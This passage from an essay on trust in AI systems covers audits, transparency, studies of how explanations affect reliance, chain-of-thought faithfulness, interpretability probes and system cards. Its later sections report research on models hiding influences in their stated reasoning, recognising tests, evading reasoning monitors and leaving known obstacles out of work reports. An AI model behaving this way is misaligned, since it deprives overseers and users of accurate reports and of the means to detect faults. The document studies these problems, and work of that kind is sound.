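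In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill writes that a good inspection can give institutions a reason to behave well and give non-experts indirect evidence about work they cannot judge directly. An inspection can do one of these without the other. A technical audit may lead a company to fix its assistant but leave patients with a report they cannot use. A simple ranking is easier to use but may mislead them. O'Neill's example is school league tables that treat top grades in all subjects as equivalent, although many people doubt that they are.

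Asking whether to trust the inspectors is still worthwhile if they are easier to check than the system. A patient who knows no pharmacy cannot judge an assistant's answers about medicines, but may be able to find out who paid for the audit, whether a second auditor got similar results, and whether the first has missed serious faults before. Nguyen describes a similar method from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. People can see that bridges stay up, so they have reason to trust engineers. Engineers can judge materials scientists, who can judge some physicists, and so on to experts whom the public could never assess directly. The method still requires trust at every step.

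In *Glass Hospitals*, Almassi (2025) adds that medical experts have to interpret information differently for different patients. Someone deciding whether to ask an AI assistant about a rash needs to know how often it misses serious conditions, while a hospital choosing software may need the complete test results.

### Evidence, interests and the user's own reasons

A company can disclose, or help users discover, the evidence that its AI system is reliable, the interests of the people who built it, and the users' own reasons for trusting it. All three are easy to confuse with how the system works.

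When an AI system is opaque, people lose only the evidence they could get by reading its rules. Testers can still publish how accurate its answers are. Google Translate used to translate a gender-neutral Turkish sentence as "he is a doctor" and a similar one as "she is a nurse". Someone who knew both languages could spot this pattern without examining the model. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, therefore proposes that when people cannot understand how a system reached a decision, they should at least have a way to challenge it. A rejected job applicant could then ask a person to reconsider the application.

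Developers can disclose who paid for a network and how they earn money from it even when the network itself is opaque. Walmsley calls openness about a system's relationship with its developers and users "outward" transparency, and thinks it may be straightforward to achieve even when the system's inner workings are obscure. When people cannot find these things out, the usual reason is secrecy. The company behind COMPAS, for instance, treats its calculations as trade secrets. Bryson (2021), in *two minute statement on just ai*, argues that developers could document every action they take in building and using a system, so that others can trace who is accountable. Such records could show that the sales department had asked for a change, though they would not explain what a network had learned.

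Andrada and colleagues note that the European Commission's expert group included business models among the things that should be transparent. A user who knew the business model would not know from that alone whether it had affected a particular answer. If a hotel chain pays an assistant's maker, someone could investigate by asking for recommendations in many cities and comparing how often the assistant recommends the chain's hotels and similar ones that do not pay. The model's opacity makes investigating harder because nobody can look up whether the model favours the chain. But users would not think to run the test unless they knew about the payment.

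Users can examine their reasons for trusting an AI system even if they cannot see how it works, but they may misjudge those reasons. A user may sincerely say they trust an assistant for its accuracy when its friendly tone matters more. They could test this by having a friend rewrite some of its answers in a curt style and seeing whether they still believe them. The test is rough because people may notice the change and correct for it.

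Long use can also weaken a user's reason for trust without the user noticing. Andrada and colleagues point out that technology can change its users in hidden ways, as when reliance on satellite navigation affects people's ability to find their way. Likewise, a writer who has stopped proofreading may become worse at judging corrections. They might still say, "I would notice if it made mistakes", but this would be less true than it was a year earlier.

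### Using the reasons to decide about transfer

Someone who knows why they trust an assistant can ask whether the same reason applies to a new task or system. The table applies this question to four reasons the grammar user might have.

| Reason for trust | Medical advice from the same assistant | Grammar from its next version | Grammar from a rival's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user checked hundreds of corrections | Some evidence of general ability | Good evidence if the update was small | Some evidence, if the two are similar |
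| The assistant is friendly | No support | No support | No support |
| The maker loses customers who notice mistakes | Little support, as patients may not notice | Applies | Applies to the rival too |
| An independent auditor tested it | Only if the audit covered medicine | Only if the auditor tested that version | Only if the auditor tested the rival |

Friendliness is the most dangerous of these reasons because it carries over easily. The assistant will be just as friendly when answering questions about medicines as when correcting punctuation, so a user who trusts it for its manner will see no reason to be more careful with medicines. A user who relies on an audit can look up what the audit covered.

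Someone who knows that their trust rests on having checked hundreds of grammar corrections still has to judge how well accuracy in grammar predicts accuracy in travel planning. But a user who realises they were about to trust an itinerary because it was well written can check the ferry times before booking.

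## What explanations and disclosures do to trust

An itinerary that gives a reason for each stop is easier to believe than a bare list of places, but the reasons may not help a traveller notice that a museum is closed. Researchers who study explanations assess three things: measured trust, which is what people say about a system, usually on a rating scale; reliance, which is how closely they follow it; and correct reliance, which is following it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. An explanation that raises only the first two increases trust without making it better founded.

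### Apartment prices in New York

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear regression. This model multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and adds the results. Some participants could see these numbers, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the predictions. The experiments also varied whether the model used two features or eight. Hiding the numbers did not change the predictions, so any effect on participants came from what they could see.

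People who saw the two-feature model's numbers were better at guessing what it would predict, so they did understand it. But they followed it no more closely than others followed a hidden eight-feature model. This made their predictions less accurate on ordinary apartments, where the model's own predictions were better than participants' adjusted ones. In the first experiment, people were slightly more confident in the visible two-feature model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. The second experiment, with lower prices, found no significant difference in confidence.

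Seeing the numbers also made people worse at correcting a mistake. The researchers invented a small apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. In the first two experiments, participants who could see the numbers corrected this prediction less than those who could not. The reported test statistics imply fairly small differences of about 0.2 and 0.35 standard deviations.

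In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, at about 0.35 standard deviations, but not among participants who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers overloaded people, who then failed to notice the extra bathrooms.

The researchers had seen from the same numbers that the model would overvalue bathrooms, and they designed the strange apartment accordingly. Transparency therefore helped them find a fault in the model, although it hindered participants who were trying to price the apartment. The participants were members of the public using a very simple model, and experts might have done better. Still, the result is a good reason to test whether an explanation helps its intended readers before assuming that it does.

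### Explanations, sources and stated confidence

Many later studies have measured only trust. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, found a positive and statistically significant correlation between explainability and trust, though results differed greatly between studies. Everett and colleagues say the evidence that interpretability increases trust is mixed, and *‘Opacity’ and ‘Trust’* (Freiman, McAndrews and colleagues, 2025) disputes the conventional view that less opacity always brings more trust. Even a strong correlation would not show that explanations help people trust the right systems, since a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer would also raise trust.

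*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Sunnie Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured correct reliance directly. (A different Kim wrote the paper on correlated errors.) The study gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from an imaginary language model called Theta. The researchers had prepared these answers with real AI products, so they could control whether each one was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it had links to sources.

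Explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers by a smaller amount and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Explanations and sources each made participants more confident in their final answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

When explanations make people rely more on both right and wrong answers, the net effect depends on how often the assistant is right. Suppose that people accept 75% of an assistant's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones without explanations, and 90% and 75% with them. If 80 of its 100 answers are right, explanations raise the number that people correctly accept or reject from 70 to 77. If only 40 are right, that number falls from 60 to 51. The same explanations could therefore help a user with grammar and harm them with medical questions, and the user would feel more confident in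 both cases. Sources don't have this problem, because they increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones.

Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when there was no explanation. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, so this result rests on very few examples. It is still plausible, because people can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject, whereas a consistent explanation built on a false fact gives them no such clue. Sources also have limits, since some links in AI answers lead to pages that do not support the claim, and people rarely clicked the links in an earlier study of AI search that Kim and colleagues mention.

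The kind of help that works best also depends on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations written by language models led to the best performance on logic problems set in words. This makes sense because readers can check the reasoning using only what is on the page, whereas they would need another source to check a ferry time in an itinerary.

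An assistant can also state its confidence, for example as a percentage for each possible answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites evidence that such percentages sometimes help users rely on AI correctly more than explanations do. Kim and colleagues report that, in studies of language models, some ways of expressing uncertainty help and others do not. The effect must depend largely on whether the stated confidence is accurate. If the answers an assistant marks as 90% certain are right only 60% of the time, a user who trusts the figure will be worse off than one who ignores it.

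People can also trust too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, found that participants missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI, and that it misled them on 1.7% of the occasions when it could have. The paper also cites a systematic review that found under-reliance more common than over-reliance. An explanation that made people trust AI more without helping them judge when it was right might therefore improve their results in some settings, but the benefit would disappear if the next system were less accurate.

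A better aim is to help people learn where a system fails. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes research in which people made better decisions about what to delegate when explanations showed how the model's reasoning differed from a person's. It also warns that a fluent explanation can make readers think they understand the subject when they don't.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) found that telling lay users about a model's weaknesses had no consistent effect on the gap between their trust and the model's actual performance. What the researchers told users made a statistically significant difference in only three of six analyses of trust during the task. The set of examples people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation. Someone whose first few cases are unrepresentative may therefore misjudge a system even if its maker has been honest about its faults.

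### Whether stated reasoning is faithful

The apartment model consisted of its numbers, so participants who saw them saw how it worked. A language model generates its explanation as it does any other output, so the explanation may not describe what led to the answer.

Many language models now write out reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls this reasoning faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer. Researchers can't easily observe that process, so they look for inconsistencies in behaviour. For instance, they might ask a model whether one river is longer than another, then swap the rivers and ask again. If the model says yes both times and gives a different argument each time, something other than those arguments probably produced at least one of the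 answers. Models trained to reason at length did better than others on such tests, but were still not entirely faithful.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether a model's chain of thought discloses what influenced its answer. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

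A later test, *Lie to Me* (2026), reported a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. A gap this large suggests that the rate depends heavily on the choice of questions and hints and on what counts as mentioning a hint. *Lie to Me* also cites earlier work which concluded that a model's faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning. So neither figure is the probability that an assistant's stated reasons for recommending a hotel are the real ones. Both tests also check only for one influence that the researchers planted, so they cannot show how often a model leaves out influences that nobody knew about.

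These rates are also a poor guide to newer models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well people can detect problems by reading a model's reasoning. It measured this indirectly, by how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning and how far they can control the reasoning they write. Improvements in basic training and some design changes made models better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, could increase models' control over what they write, as could training on text written by other models. OpenAI admits that both measures are imperfect, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor in this way.

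### Reading a model's internal activity

If a model's written reasoning is unreliable, researchers can look inside the model instead. Researchers in this field, called mechanistic interpretability, originally hoped to explain networks completely. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes their attempts. They first looked for single neurons that each stood for one concept, such as cats, and mostly failed to find them. In 2023 they had more success with combinations of neurons. One combination in a very small model seemed to represent God, though it might respond to any vaguely religious text. But the methods worked poorly on full-sized models, and teams that mapped the same model got different results.

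Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Anthropic's team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, partly because written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

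A linear probe is one of the simpler tools. Researchers record a model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, while it processes text about a concept, and find the typical pattern. If a similar pattern appears later, the model is probably using that concept. Anthropic used such a probe in tests that tempted a Claude Mythos model to cheat, and found signs in 8% to 17% of cases that the model recognised it was being tested. But a probe can detect only concepts that researchers thought to look for, and may miss even those in unfamiliar contexts.

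Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove the need to choose a concept in advance. Their method uses two copies of the language model under study:

1. The first copy learns to turn a piece of internal activity into a written description.
2. The second copy learns to turn the description back into numbers.
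3. Training rewards the pair when the new numbers are close to the original ones.

The second step is impossible if a description omits too much, so the descriptions become more informative over time. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model had treated a situation as a test without saying so.

The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. The two copies could in principle develop a private code in which a misleading phrase still helped the second copy recover the numbers, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main cases by other methods. According to Lindsey, turning internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

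Some researchers are more hopeful about a complete account. Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence and that people can now understand most neurons, even in very large models. That evidence included a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and the last layer of an early image model, where almost none of the neurons made sense. With ordinary design improvements and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer become easy to interpret. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this work important but not a sign that researchers will soon solve interpretability. Even a full list of what each neuron responds to would fall short of what Creel calls functional transparency, because it wouldn't explain how billions of neurons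 combine to produce a piece of medical advice.

### What a system card covers

Almost all users have to rely on what a model's developer reports, because they cannot inspect the model's internal activity. The main report on a particular model is usually its system card, which describes how the developer tested the model and what it found. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers topics including attempts to get round the model's safeguards, hidden instructions in web pages, false statements and deception of users. It also includes evaluations by outside bodies, among them the UK AI Security Institute.

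The card is much more useful for some questions than for others. Its section on whether people can monitor the model takes up about 28 pages, while the one on health takes up about two. A company deciding whether to let the model run unsupervised would find plenty of relevant evidence. A patient who wants to know how often the model is wrong about combining medicines would find much less and have to judge whether a general health benchmark included similar questions.

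OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two and a half months later. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the model's card, which compares the two versions. The new model performed similarly on most tests of alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI also found that the safeguards had become less resistant to attack, and adjusted which requests the model refuses.

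Someone who had assumed that the September card still applied would have been right about most of these results, but wrong about whether the model's reports on its own work were as complete as before. That completeness matters a great deal to a user who reads the report instead of checking the work. They could not have known from the old card which result would change. The new model may also behave differently even where its scores are the same, since it seems to recognise more of the tests. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores are a sign of losing ground for roughly this reason.

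A system card is therefore direct evidence about one version and a starting estimate for the next. Two successive cards are more useful than one because they show which kinds of result tend to persist. The comparison works only if the developer repeats the tests and reports the ones that went badly, as OpenAI did here.

Safety frameworks, which set out how a company intends to manage the risks of its models, carry over more easily because they are about the company. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal the company set in February 2026, which was to match the performance of all the outsiders it pays to look for ways round its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The deadline was January 2027, and Anthropic reported that it had met the goal on 6 October 2026. Anthropic can use the method again on its next model's safeguards, so outsiders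 have some reason to expect similar testing there, but they learn nothing about how accurate that model's answers will be.

Companies can also revise their frameworks. Anthropic removes a goal from its current roadmap once it has completed or "meaningfully modified" it, but keeps the old wording and dates in a public archive. Outsiders can compare what the company promised with what it later reported, and compile a track record for the company itself. However, Anthropic decides when a goal counts as complete.
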